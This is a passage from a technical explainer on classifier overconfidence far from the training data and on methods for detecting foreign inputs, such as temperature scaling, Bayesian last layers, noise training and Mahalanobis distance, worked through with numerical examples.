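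### Drift towards a constant prediction

If foreign images produce weaker features, predictions should become less certain as images become more foreign. Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and one transformer for text. To measure how foreign a test set was, they trained a second, simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Their measure was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct source, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly.

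They compared each network's predictions with the best constant prediction, the one that minimizes the training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, which is 10% per class for CIFAR-10. Over five training runs per setting, predictions generally moved closer to the constant as the test sets became easier to distinguish from the training data. Shrinking outputs alone would not explain all of this, because networks that predicted a number together with its variance gave a larger variance for images less like the training data.

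This happens because each layer passes on only the part of its input that its weights use. Suppose a layer's weights use only the first two of three activations. The activations (3, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 4) both have length 5, but the part the layer uses has length 5 in the first case and 3 in the second. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that rotation and noise moved activations away from the directions that the next layer's weights use, and the signal shrank from layer to layer. When they set a late layer's activations to zero, so that only learned constants determined the output, the output came close to the best constant prediction. They saw the same pattern in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

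A network's drift towards a constant prediction can also be used to make it abstain on unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a correct label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4 and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction assigns a higher reward to abstaining than to any label. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as its inputs became less like the training data. A standard classifier cannot abstain, even when its probabilities become more equal.

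The experiments provide limited evidence about foreign classes for two reasons. Most of the test sets showed the training classes in new conditions, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, so the inputs still had a correct label. The foreign test set for the transformer, a small language model called DistilBERT, contained only product reviews that the network had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have low confidence anyway, so this selection may have caused part of the drift.

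Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digit images that they altered to mislead a classifier produced larger activations than the originals, and predictions farther from the constant. The predictions of a network that estimates age from face photographs moved towards the constant when they blurred the images, but away from it when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

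Predictions can tend to move towards a constant without getting close to it. Hein and colleagues' results for noise fit this pattern. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, mean confidence fell from 94.9% on test images to 82.5% on smoothed noise, still far above the 10% that a uniform prediction over the ten classes would give.

### Which networks does the theorem cover?

Batch normalization, a standard component of convolutional networks, doesn't affect the theorem. During training it rescales each activation using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of images. At test time it uses stored values, so an activation t becomes

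g(t − m)/s + b

with four fixed numbers g, m, s and b. This is an affine function, which one can merge with the weights of the layer before it. If m = 2, s = 4, g = 1 and b = 0, activations of 10 and 100 become 2 and 24.5, so large inputs still produce large outputs.

Layer normalization instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the current input's activations. Each activation t becomes (t − μ)/σ, which is usually then multiplied by a learned scale and added to a learned constant. The activations (1, 2, 3) become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so do (100, 200, 300). Since σ grows with the input, the function is not piecewise affine, and the proof no longer applies.

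Whatever the input, n activations have a length of at most √n after this step, before the learned scale and constant. If a linear layer follows directly, the gap between the logits of classes k and j obeys

|fₖ − fⱼ| ≤ √n ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖ + |bₖ − bⱼ|

where the weights and constants include the learned ones from the normalization. The logits of any such network are therefore bounded, however it was trained. Many transformers have a normalization layer in this position. Their attention layers also fall outside the theorem, because they combine activations using weights that depend on the input. A language model's input, moreover, is a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary, which nobody can multiply by α.

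Layer normalization does not prevent the drift towards a constant. Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalization, with layer normalization and with neither. Normalization fixes the length of the activations but not their direction, so the next layer's weights can still filter out most of the signal.

### How strong is the guarantee from layer normalization?

The bound above depends on the finished network's weights. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, derived one from the training data and the network's design. They consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks that start from random weights and minimize squared error by gradient descent until training converges. Averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network's output is then

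f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

The sum is over the training inputs xᵢ, and the coefficients cᵢ do not depend on x. The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a small training step on xᵢ changes the output at x.

Without layer normalization, Θ grows as x moves outward, and for some training sets the average output grows without limit. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) had shown that very wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent, like narrower ones, approach a linear function in every direction from the origin.

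With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, Ziomek and colleagues prove that Θ(x, x) ≤ C for every x. Because Θ is an inner product, |Θ(x, xᵢ)| cannot exceed C either, so

|f(x)| ≤ C Σᵢ |cᵢ|

at any distance from the training data. Small networks of ordinary width behaved accordingly. With two hidden layers of 128 units, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off. In a test on proteins larger than any in training, layer normalization raised the share of variance that the predictions explained from 31% to 50%.

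These networks predicted quantities, and the theorem does not carry over to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Squared error pulls outputs towards fixed targets. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, however, cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits are scaled up together, so training may have no finite end point.

The training process also matters for the bound. In Proposition 3.4, Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound holds for all networks with layer normalization that minimize the training loss. A simplified version of their construction has one activation z and feeds the four values (M, z, −z, −M) into layer normalization, where M is a large constant. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is √((M² + z²)/2). If the next layer multiplies the second output by M/√2, the result is

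z / √(1 + (z/M)²)

With M = 1,000, an activation of 1 stays almost exactly 1 and 100 becomes 99.5, so the normalization hardly changes activations of this size. An activation of 10,000 becomes 995, and the output never exceeds 1,000. Each such network is bounded, but a larger M can make the bound arbitrarily high without noticeably changing the outputs on the training data. The proposition therefore rules out a common bound for all well-fitted networks, but it does not show that any one of them is unbounded.

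### Why bounded logits can still give 99.99%

With two classes, a gap of 9.2 between the logits gives 99.99% confidence. In a network with 768 features, a common width for transformers, √n is about 27.7. The bound on the gap therefore allows 99.99% confidence when the difference between the two weight vectors has a length of at least 0.33.

In an extreme case, the network normalizes only two activations. The normalized values are (1, −1) if the first activation is larger and (−1, 1) if the second is larger. If the cat logit is five times the first normalized value and the dog logit is five times the second, the logits differ by 10. The confidence is then 99.995% for every input except those where the two activations are equal, whether the input lies among the training data or a million units away.

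Larger networks keep more information than just which activation is greater, so their confidence can vary with direction and can be low far from the data. But a classifier that gives some training photographs 99.99% confidence already produces logits far enough apart for that confidence. Any bound on its logits that holds for all images must therefore allow the same gap for a foreign image.

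## Can a different score or training method repair the classifier's output?

A ReLU network's softmax confidence approaches 1 far from the training data because the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing. Researchers have tried to fix this by rescaling the logits, computing a different score from them, averaging over many networks, and training on noise. A complete fix would lower the confidence, or score the input as less familiar, as α grows, but most of these methods do neither.

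### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T before softmax. Engineers usually choose T after training, using held-out data from the same source as the training data, so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

In the two-class example network, the gap along the ray α(2, 1) is 2α. Setting T = 10 reduces it to 0.2α, so the confidence reaches 99.9% at α ≈ 35 instead of α ≈ 3.5. But this also lowers confidence everywhere else, for example from 88.1% to 55.0% at α = 1.

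With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by confidence, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trained a classifier on two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. The AUROC was 0.113 with and without temperature scaling, so the classifier was usually more confident about the noise than about real photographs. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking, but in a ten-class test with noise multiplied by 2,000, it lowered the AUROC slightly, from 0.109 to 0.100.

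Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option fails for the same reason. A classifier that declines to answer when its confidence is low will still answer when its confidence is close to 100%.

### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but two popular scores keep it. The maximum logit is simply the largest fₖ. The energy score is

log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

which is the negative of a quantity called the energy. It is slightly larger than the maximum logit and very close to it when one logit dominates.

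Both scores can help when foreign images produce weaker features in a network and therefore a lower maximum logit. Li and colleagues compared confidence and maximum logit on 14 ImageNet models. On Textures, a collection of close-up patterns, all 14 models accepted fewer foreign images when maximum logit was the score. For ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, switching from confidence to maximum logit lowered FPR95 from 66.2% to 54.4% on Textures but raised it from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 training classes.

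Along the ray in the example network, however, both scores move in the wrong direction:

| α | Confidence | Confidence with T = 10 | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.550 | 2 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.731 | 30 | 30.00 |
| 10 | about 1 | 0.881 | 65 | 65.00 |
| 100 | about 1 | about 1 | 695 | 695.00 |

A detector using either score would treat the input at α = 100 as by far the most familiar of the four.

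In some networks, the maximum logit falls as the features move away from the training data. In the example, subtracting 4z₁ + 4z₂ from both logits leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but the maximum logit becomes −5α − 5, which falls as α grows. Ordinary training tends to prevent this. For a training example with features z, the usual classification loss changes the weight vector wₖ in proportion to (pₖ − yₖ)z, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The factors pₖ − yₖ sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, then shrinks that sum towards zero. If the sum is zero, the slopes of the logits along any ray average zero, so the largest slope is positive unless all of them are equal. When it is positive, the maximum logit and the energy score grow without limit along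 the ray.

### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and its prediction is the average of their probabilities. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar average from one network by running it many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off. The hope is that the individual predictions will be similar near the training data and differ elsewhere.

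Ulmer and Cinà prove that four uncertainty scores all settle at fixed values when one coordinate of the input grows without limit. They assume that all the networks use ReLU and that, in the linear region where each network ends up, its matrix V has no zero entries.

That conclusion holds under weaker assumptions. In a network's last region, the difference between any two logits is a linear function of α, so as α increases, it either grows in magnitude without bound or stays constant. The network's probabilities converge in both cases, and so does any continuous function of several networks' probabilities.

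The fixed value can be high or low. Suppose five networks each become certain about one of two classes. The four scores then depend on how the networks split:

| Score | Meaning | All five choose A | Three choose A, two choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Largest average probability | 1 | 0.6 |
| Class variance | Variance of each class's probability across networks, averaged over classes | 0 | 0.24 |
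| Predictive entropy | Spread of the average probabilities | 0 | 0.67 |
| Mutual information | Predictive entropy minus the networks' average entropy | 0 | 0.67 |

The theorem rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance, but an ensemble can still flag a far input if its members' predictions differ. Ordinary training does nothing to make them differ. Each network extends its own last linear piece, and networks trained on the same data may extend theirs in similar directions.

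Ulmer and Cinà's plots for a synthetic dataset of two interlocking half-moons show large open regions of constant certainty for dropout and for an ordinary ensemble. The effect is weaker in an ensemble whose training method encourages its members to differ.

### A Bayesian last layer

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, even if many others would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that doing this in the last layer alone is enough to keep a two-class network's confidence below 1.

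A two-class network needs only one logit, the gap between the two classes, which it computes as w · φ(x). Let w have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit then has mean μ · φ and variance φᵀΣφ. If the features double in length, the mean doubles, but so does the standard deviation. Averaging the class probability over this distribution gives approximately σ(s), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) and

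s = μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far along a ray, the numerator and the denominator both grow in proportion to α, so s levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.4) that the limit of the confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ))

where λ is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction. The theorem covers two-class networks and relies on the approximation above. The bound is below 1 if λ is positive, but it can be far above the uniform value of 0.5.

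In practice, Σ comes from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the peak of the weight distribution around the trained weights. The network needs no retraining, and the boundary between the two classes does not move under the same approximation.

In experiments, this usually worked well for extreme inputs. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the mean confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 fell from 98.7% to 17.4%, and the AUROC rose from 0.109 to 1.000. The mean confidence on real test images also fell, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The method failed on MNIST, where the network had 99.9% confidence on the scaled noise and the AUROC was 0.096. A Bayesian treatment of all the layers reduced the confidence on this noise to 55.6%. The gain was small for ordinary images from another dataset. For example, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

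### Does the effect survive more training data?

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a Bayesian network's weights cannot be the same as uncertainty about whether an input is foreign. More training data narrows the range of plausible weights, and unlimited data would remove the uncertainty about them, but foreign inputs would still exist.

One experiment compared a Bayesian last layer with an ordinary one, each sorting ImageNet features into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the Bayesian layer became worse at detecting foreign inputs, and its performance approached that of the ordinary layer.

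The example network shows how large the effect can be. Its logit gap has μ = (2, −2), and its features along the ray are (2α, α). Suppose each weight has a variance of 1, and a training set 100 times larger reduces this to 0.01, in line with the usual rule that variance falls in proportion to the number of examples:

| α | Ordinary network | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 | Variance 1 plus a cubic term |
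|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.879 | 0.749 |
| 10 | about 1 | 0.806 | 0.99999 | 0.695 |
| 100 | about 1 | 0.806 | 0.999999 | 0.577 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.806 | 0.999999 | 0.5 |

With a variance of 0.01, the confidence still has a limit below 1, but the limit is too close to 1 for the difference to matter in practice. The rule applies only to directions in which the training features vary. If a foreign input activates a feature that is zero for all the training data, that feature's weight is still as uncertain as it was before training.

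The last column shows a remedy from *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). The method adds a random function to each logit without changing its mean. The function's variance grows as α³, so the logit's standard deviation grows as α^1.5 while its mean grows only as α, and s shrinks to 0.

The cubic growth comes from imagining infinitely many extra ReLU units with random weights. In one dimension, a unit that switches on at c has the value x − c at a point x beyond it, and so contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². Adding up the contributions of units spread evenly between 0 and x gives

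∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

A more distant input has passed more of these switching points, and the units already switched on have larger values. A finite network has a limited number of switching points, so its variance eventually grows only with the square of the distance.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that the confidence then tends to exactly 1/K for K classes along every ray from the origin. Like the earlier result, this relies on approximations to the Bayesian average. The objection about more training data does not apply to this limit, because the added variance is close to zero near the training data and training hardly affects it elsewhere. Convergence can be slow, though, and in the example the confidence is still 57.7% at α = 100.

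To improve detection at ordinary distances, they also placed such units on the network's internal representations. Their comparison gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five foreign datasets:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 28.4 | 34.9 | 17.6 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
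| Bayesian last layer | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| With infinite features | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| With infinite features, tuned on noise | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The extension helped greatly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-100 even the best version accepted 63% of the foreign images. The proof concerns inputs at unlimited distance, and most foreign photographs are much closer to the training data.

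### Training on noise

Another approach is to show the network inputs from no class during training and penalize it for being confident about them. Hein and colleagues call the basic version confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). It minimizes

average of −log p_y(x) + λ · average of maxₖ log pₖ(Z)

The first average is the usual classification loss over training images x with correct label y. The second, weighted by λ, is the penalty over noise images Z. It is smallest when all K classes have probability 1/K. In the experiments, λ was 1 and half of each training batch was smoothed noise.

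CEDA can leave high confidence just beside the noise images it used. Adversarial confidence-enhanced training (ACET) therefore replaces the penalty at Z with the largest penalty at any nearby image u:

max over ‖u − Z‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of maxₖ log pₖ(u)

The condition means that no pixel of u may differ from Z by more than 0.3. At each training step, a 40-step search looks for the worst such image. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, confidence gave these AUROCs:

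| Foreign images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

The CEDA network's mean confidence was 10.0% on smoothed noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, but 98.5% on noise that a search had altered to raise the network's confidence. ACET closed this gap. Both methods helped with house numbers but not with CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training images much more than noise does. Test error hardly changed, at 8.87% for ordinary training and CEDA and 8.44% for ACET.

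An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem about rays also applies to it. The penalty covers only images near the noise and does not control the logits' slopes in the regions that extend to infinity. For CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median α at which uniform noise received 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For MNIST, the median rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵, which no real input could reach, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

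Outlier exposure applies the penalty to real foreign images instead of noise. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, using photographs from other classes. The network became better at detecting most foreign datasets, though not MNIST digits. It also lost more than 10% in accuracy on CIFAR-10's own classes when the images came from other collections or contained noise and blur. Training a network to be unsure about foreign images can therefore make it worse at recognizing familiar classes in unusual images.

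Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Adding a model of the inputs

A separate model that estimates how common an input is can also make it possible to prove that a classifier has low confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues had considered this approach less promising because image-generating models sometimes assign a higher probability density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) obtains such guarantees with much simpler density models, mixtures of Gaussians.

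The method fits one mixture to the training inputs and another to a sample of foreign inputs, together with the classifier. With equal prior odds, the probability of class k is

p(k | x) = [p(k | x, in) · p(x | in) + p(x | out)/K] / [p(x | in) + p(x | out)]

Liu and colleagues derived this blend of softmax and equal probabilities as the prediction with the best worst-case performance. Here, the density models supply the probability that the input is familiar.

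Far from the training data, the classifier's weight in the blend tends to zero if the widest Gaussian for foreign inputs is wider than every Gaussian for training inputs. Suppose, in one dimension, that both are centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for training inputs and 2 for foreign ones. At x = 3 the training density is only about 7% of the foreign density, so even if softmax gives 100%, the final confidence with two classes is 53.2%. At x = 6 it is 50.0001%. The softmax probability cannot offset the shrinking weight because it never exceeds 1. If the training Gaussian were the wider one, its weight would tend to 1 and the final confidence would approach softmax's 100%.

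Such a guarantee depends on the density models rather than on the classifier's logits, and it offers little assurance about foreign photographs that lie close to the training images in pixel space. Li and colleagues also give an example in which a better density model is a worse detector. Familiar inputs come from a normal distribution centred at 0 and foreign inputs from one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. A density centred at 0 fits the familiar inputs perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855 when used as the score. A density centred far to the left fits them badly, but it ranks inputs from left to right and gives an AUROC of 0.921. The best score therefore depends on where the foreign inputs are, and a second density model can supply that information only if the sample it is fitted to resembles the foreign inputs that will occur.

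### Uncertainty about the label

A classifier may have low confidence in an ordinary input only because several labels fit it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images in ImageNet, then tested how well logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD photographs, which fit none of the labels. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

The opposite error occurs when an image from outside the training classes clearly fits one label better than the others. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet, logit-based scores were close to chance at distinguishing the striped patterns in the Textures dataset from ImageNet images.

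Across the 14 ImageNet models and three foreign datasets, softmax confidence averaged an FPR95 of 66.5%. Larger models did better but still made many errors. With ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, thresholding confidence accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 48% of the textures.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in text, using a version of the language model BART that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on Multi-NLI, the dataset it was trained on. On SNLI, which contains similar pairs based on image captions, four logit-based scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%, compared with 95% for a random score.

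However, SNLI is a questionable test of foreign inputs because it uses the same three labels. If the model classifies a caption pair correctly, its high confidence is justified. QNLI is a better test. Each pair consists of a question and a Wikipedia sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer. None of BART's three labels is meant for that task, but the scores still accepted 83% to 88% of the pairs.

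## Why can a distance between features reveal what confidence hides?

A logit-based score depends on the features only through one number per class. If a ten-class network has 512 features, its final layer reduces them to ten logits, and softmax keeps only the nine independent differences between those. A distance-based score compares all 512 features with those of the training examples, so it can respond when an input fits every class poorly or has unusual values in features that hardly affect the choice of class.

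### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a distance-based score for classifiers that are already trained. One runs the training images through the network and computes the class means μₖ and the shared covariance

Σ = average of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ over all training images

where zᵢ holds the features of image i and μ is the mean of that image's class. The score of a new input with features z is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

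M(x) = −minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The factor Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to features that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 around their class means. A deviation of 1 in the first feature adds 1/2² = 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 1/0.1² = 100.

This score does not use the final layer's weights. Even so, when Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, they got about the same accuracy as with softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

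### What softmax cancels

Lee and colleagues motivated the score with a textbook result about Gaussian distributions. Suppose the features of each class k have a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ, all classes share the covariance Σ, and class k makes up a share βₖ of the data. The density of class k at z is then proportional to exp(−dₖ²/2), where dₖ² is the squared Mahalanobis distance to μₖ. Multiplying it out gives

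dₖ² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2μₖᵀΣ⁻¹z + μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ

The first term is the same for every class. To get the probability of class k, Bayes' rule divides its weighted density by the sum over all classes, so the factor exp(−zᵀΣ⁻¹z/2) appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The rest is a softmax with weights and constants

wₖ = Σ⁻¹μₖ

bₖ = −μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ/2 + log βₖ

The cancelled term is the only one that grows with the square of the features. Without it, the probabilities show which class fits best but not how well it fits.

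The two-class example network has exactly this form. Let the class means be (3, 1) for A and (1, 3) for B, let Σ be the identity matrix, and let the classes be equally common. The weights are then (3, 1) and (1, 3), and both constants are −10/2 = −5, apart from a log βₖ that is the same for both classes and so has no effect. For the input α(2, 1), the features are (2α, α):

| α | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Half the difference | Confidence in A |
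|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 65 | 85 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 10 | 370 | 410 | 20 | about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The logit gap, 2α, is half the difference between the squared distances. At α = 10, neither class fits. The density of class A is only e⁻¹⁸⁵ times its peak value, but the density of class B is smaller by a factor of about 500 million. The confidence depends only on the ratio of these two densities.

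The same calculation explains why the energy score fails along this ray. Under the Gaussian model, the logarithm of the total density at z is, up to a constant,

log Σₖ exp(fₖ) − zᵀΣ⁻¹z/2

where Σₖ denotes a sum over the classes. The energy score is the first part alone. At α = 10 it is 65, which looks very familiar, while the full expression is 65 − 250 = −185.

The derivation shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax, but a network with a linear final layer produces a softmax of this form whatever the distribution of its features. The softmax therefore doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues claim only that they "might" be. Real features often violate the assumption, but M(x) is still a distance. The class means have to come from the training features because the trained weights don't determine them. Adding the same vector to every weight vector would imply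 different means without changing any of the probabilities.

### Distance to the nearest training examples

The k-nearest-neighbour distance does not use class means or covariance. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training feature vector, where k now means a chosen number of neighbours. With k = 1, a single unusual training image whose features lie near z can make an out-of-distribution input look familiar. A larger k reduces this risk.

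In *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, Liu and Qin (2024) computed the nearest-neighbour distance for CIFAR-10 with k = 50, searching the whole training set. For ImageNet, they report an AUROC of 0.97 on textures both with k = 1,000 and all the training images and with k = 10 and a 1% sample. On one graphics processor, their CIFAR-10 classifier took 0.53 milliseconds per image by itself, 1.95 with the nearest-neighbour distance and 2.83 with the Mahalanobis score.

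### Why the distances must grow

If a network's confidence tends to 1 along some path of inputs, both distances grow without limit along that path. The proof takes a few lines. For the confidence to tend to 1, the lead of the top class k over every other class j must grow without limit. That lead is

fₖ − fⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ) · z + (bₖ − bⱼ)

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

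‖z‖ ≥ (fₖ − fⱼ − |bₖ − bⱼ|) / ‖wₖ − wⱼ‖

The weights and constants stay the same for all inputs, so the feature norm ‖z‖ has to grow without limit.

Now let R be the length of the longest training feature vector. The distance from z to any training example's features is at least ‖z‖ − R, and the k-nearest-neighbour distance is therefore at least that large for every k. A class mean is an average of training features, so it is no longer than R either. If v is the largest variance that Σ has in any direction, then once ‖z‖ exceeds R, the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean is at least

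(‖z‖ − R)² / v

So for any threshold, a detector based on either distance flags every input beyond some point on the path. This holds on every ray where the theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts near-certainty. The argument applies to any network with a linear final layer, whether or not it uses ReLU.

In the example, a threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance would accept at least 95% of class A if its features were Gaussian. Along α(2, 1), the detector flags every input beyond α ≈ 2.48, where the confidence is 99.3%.

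The Mahalanobis half of the argument assumes that Σ has an inverse, which is false if some feature is constant across the training data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ makes it invertible. Some programs instead use a pseudoinverse, which leaves out every direction without variance, so their detectors would miss an input whose features grow only in those directions.

Published results come close to this derivation but don't give it in full. Its main step is that, with finite weights, an unbounded logit requires unbounded features. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) uses this step in another proof. The paper also states, without proof, that methods which fit Gaussians to the features "prevent arbitrarily high confidence on far-away data".

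The closest theorem concerns a learned density on the features. In *Natural Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) prove that for almost every input x to a ReLU network, the density at the features of αx tends to zero as α grows. They assume that the density has bounded derivatives and that, in every linear region, the matrix that turns inputs into features has linearly independent rows. Features taken directly from a ReLU violate the second condition wherever one of them is off, because its row is then zero. This happens in the example network when x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, but the other feature still grows there, so the distances grow too.

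Rashid and colleagues put a quadratic term back into softmax itself. They add an extra class for foreign inputs, with the logit

f = u · z² + b

where z² squares each feature and every entry of u is positive. They train this class on a separate set of foreign images and prove that, under conditions like those of Hein and colleagues, it eventually gets the highest probability along almost every ray. "Eventually" can be late. In the example, with u = (0.1, 0.1) and b = −5, the extra logit is 0.5α² − 5, while the logit of A is 7α − 5. The network remains almost certain of A at α = 10, and the extra class takes over only beyond α = 14.

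### High confidence at a short distance

The argument concerns confidence that approaches 1 along a path, so we can infer little about distance from a single confident prediction. In the example network, an input with features (4.6, 0) gets 99.99% confidence, but its squared distance to class mean A is only 3.56. If the features of class A were Gaussian, about 17% of them would lie farther from their mean than this input does.

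Distances between length-normalized features do not grow at all. Many detectors first divide every feature vector by its length, and then only its direction counts. Along α(2, 1), the cosine of the angle between the features and class mean A is

(3 · 2α + 1 · α) / (√10 · √5 α) = 7/√50 ≈ 0.99

at every α. After normalization, the features stay 0.14 from the class mean, whether α is 1 or a million. In general, the distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 2. Once a ray has entered its last linear region, the direction of the features usually settles, and so does the normalized distance. A detector may still flag the input if that direction is unusual, but no proof guarantees it.

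Cosine-based scores also keep the angle in the formula of Pearce and colleagues but drop the length of the features. *In or Out?* (2023) describes one that applies softmax to the cosines instead of the logits.

Liu and Qin's own score is also a ratio. It divides the average distance from z to the classifier's decision boundaries by the distance from z to the mean of all training features. In the example, where the overall mean is (2, 2), the score is 1 at class mean A. Along α(2, 1) it falls from 0.71 at α = 1 to 0.36 at α = 10, then levels off at 0.32. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the distant inputs, but a threshold of 0.3 would accept all of them.

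The Euclidean distance to the overall mean is nearly useless by itself on real photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Liu and Qin measured AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.59 on four other datasets. This distance must grow along every ray on which confidence tends to 1, but photographs from other datasets are evidently not inputs far along such a ray. If distance-based scores detect them, there must be another reason.

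### The first results on photographs

Lee and colleagues did get good results on photographs. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers from SVHN as foreign images:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with adjusted images | 0.983 | 7.7% |
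| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both additions | 0.991 | 3.6% |

ODIN is an improved confidence score. It uses temperature scaling and first changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. "Adjusted images" means that the pixels were changed in the same way to raise the Mahalanobis score. For the versions with several layers, Lee and colleagues took a weighted sum of scores computed at different depths of the network.

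The additions need tuning, and Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images from the same foreign dataset that they tested on. In practice, nobody has a sample of the foreign inputs a network will receive, so they also tuned on adversarial images made from the training classes. For a CIFAR-100 network with scene photographs as foreign images, this lowered the full method's AUROC from 0.982 to 0.823, compared with 0.758 for confidence. Only the version that uses just the final features needs no tuning, so its gain over confidence, from 0.899 to 0.939, is the fairest measure of what the distance itself added in that experiment.

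Using several layers doesn't always help either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ViM* that, on a large ImageNet network, the extra layers reduced the Mahalanobis score's average AUROC to 0.56, well below that of softmax confidence.

### Features that hardly affect the choice of class

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, traced the Mahalanobis score's success to information that the classifier barely uses. They split the squared distance into separate contributions:

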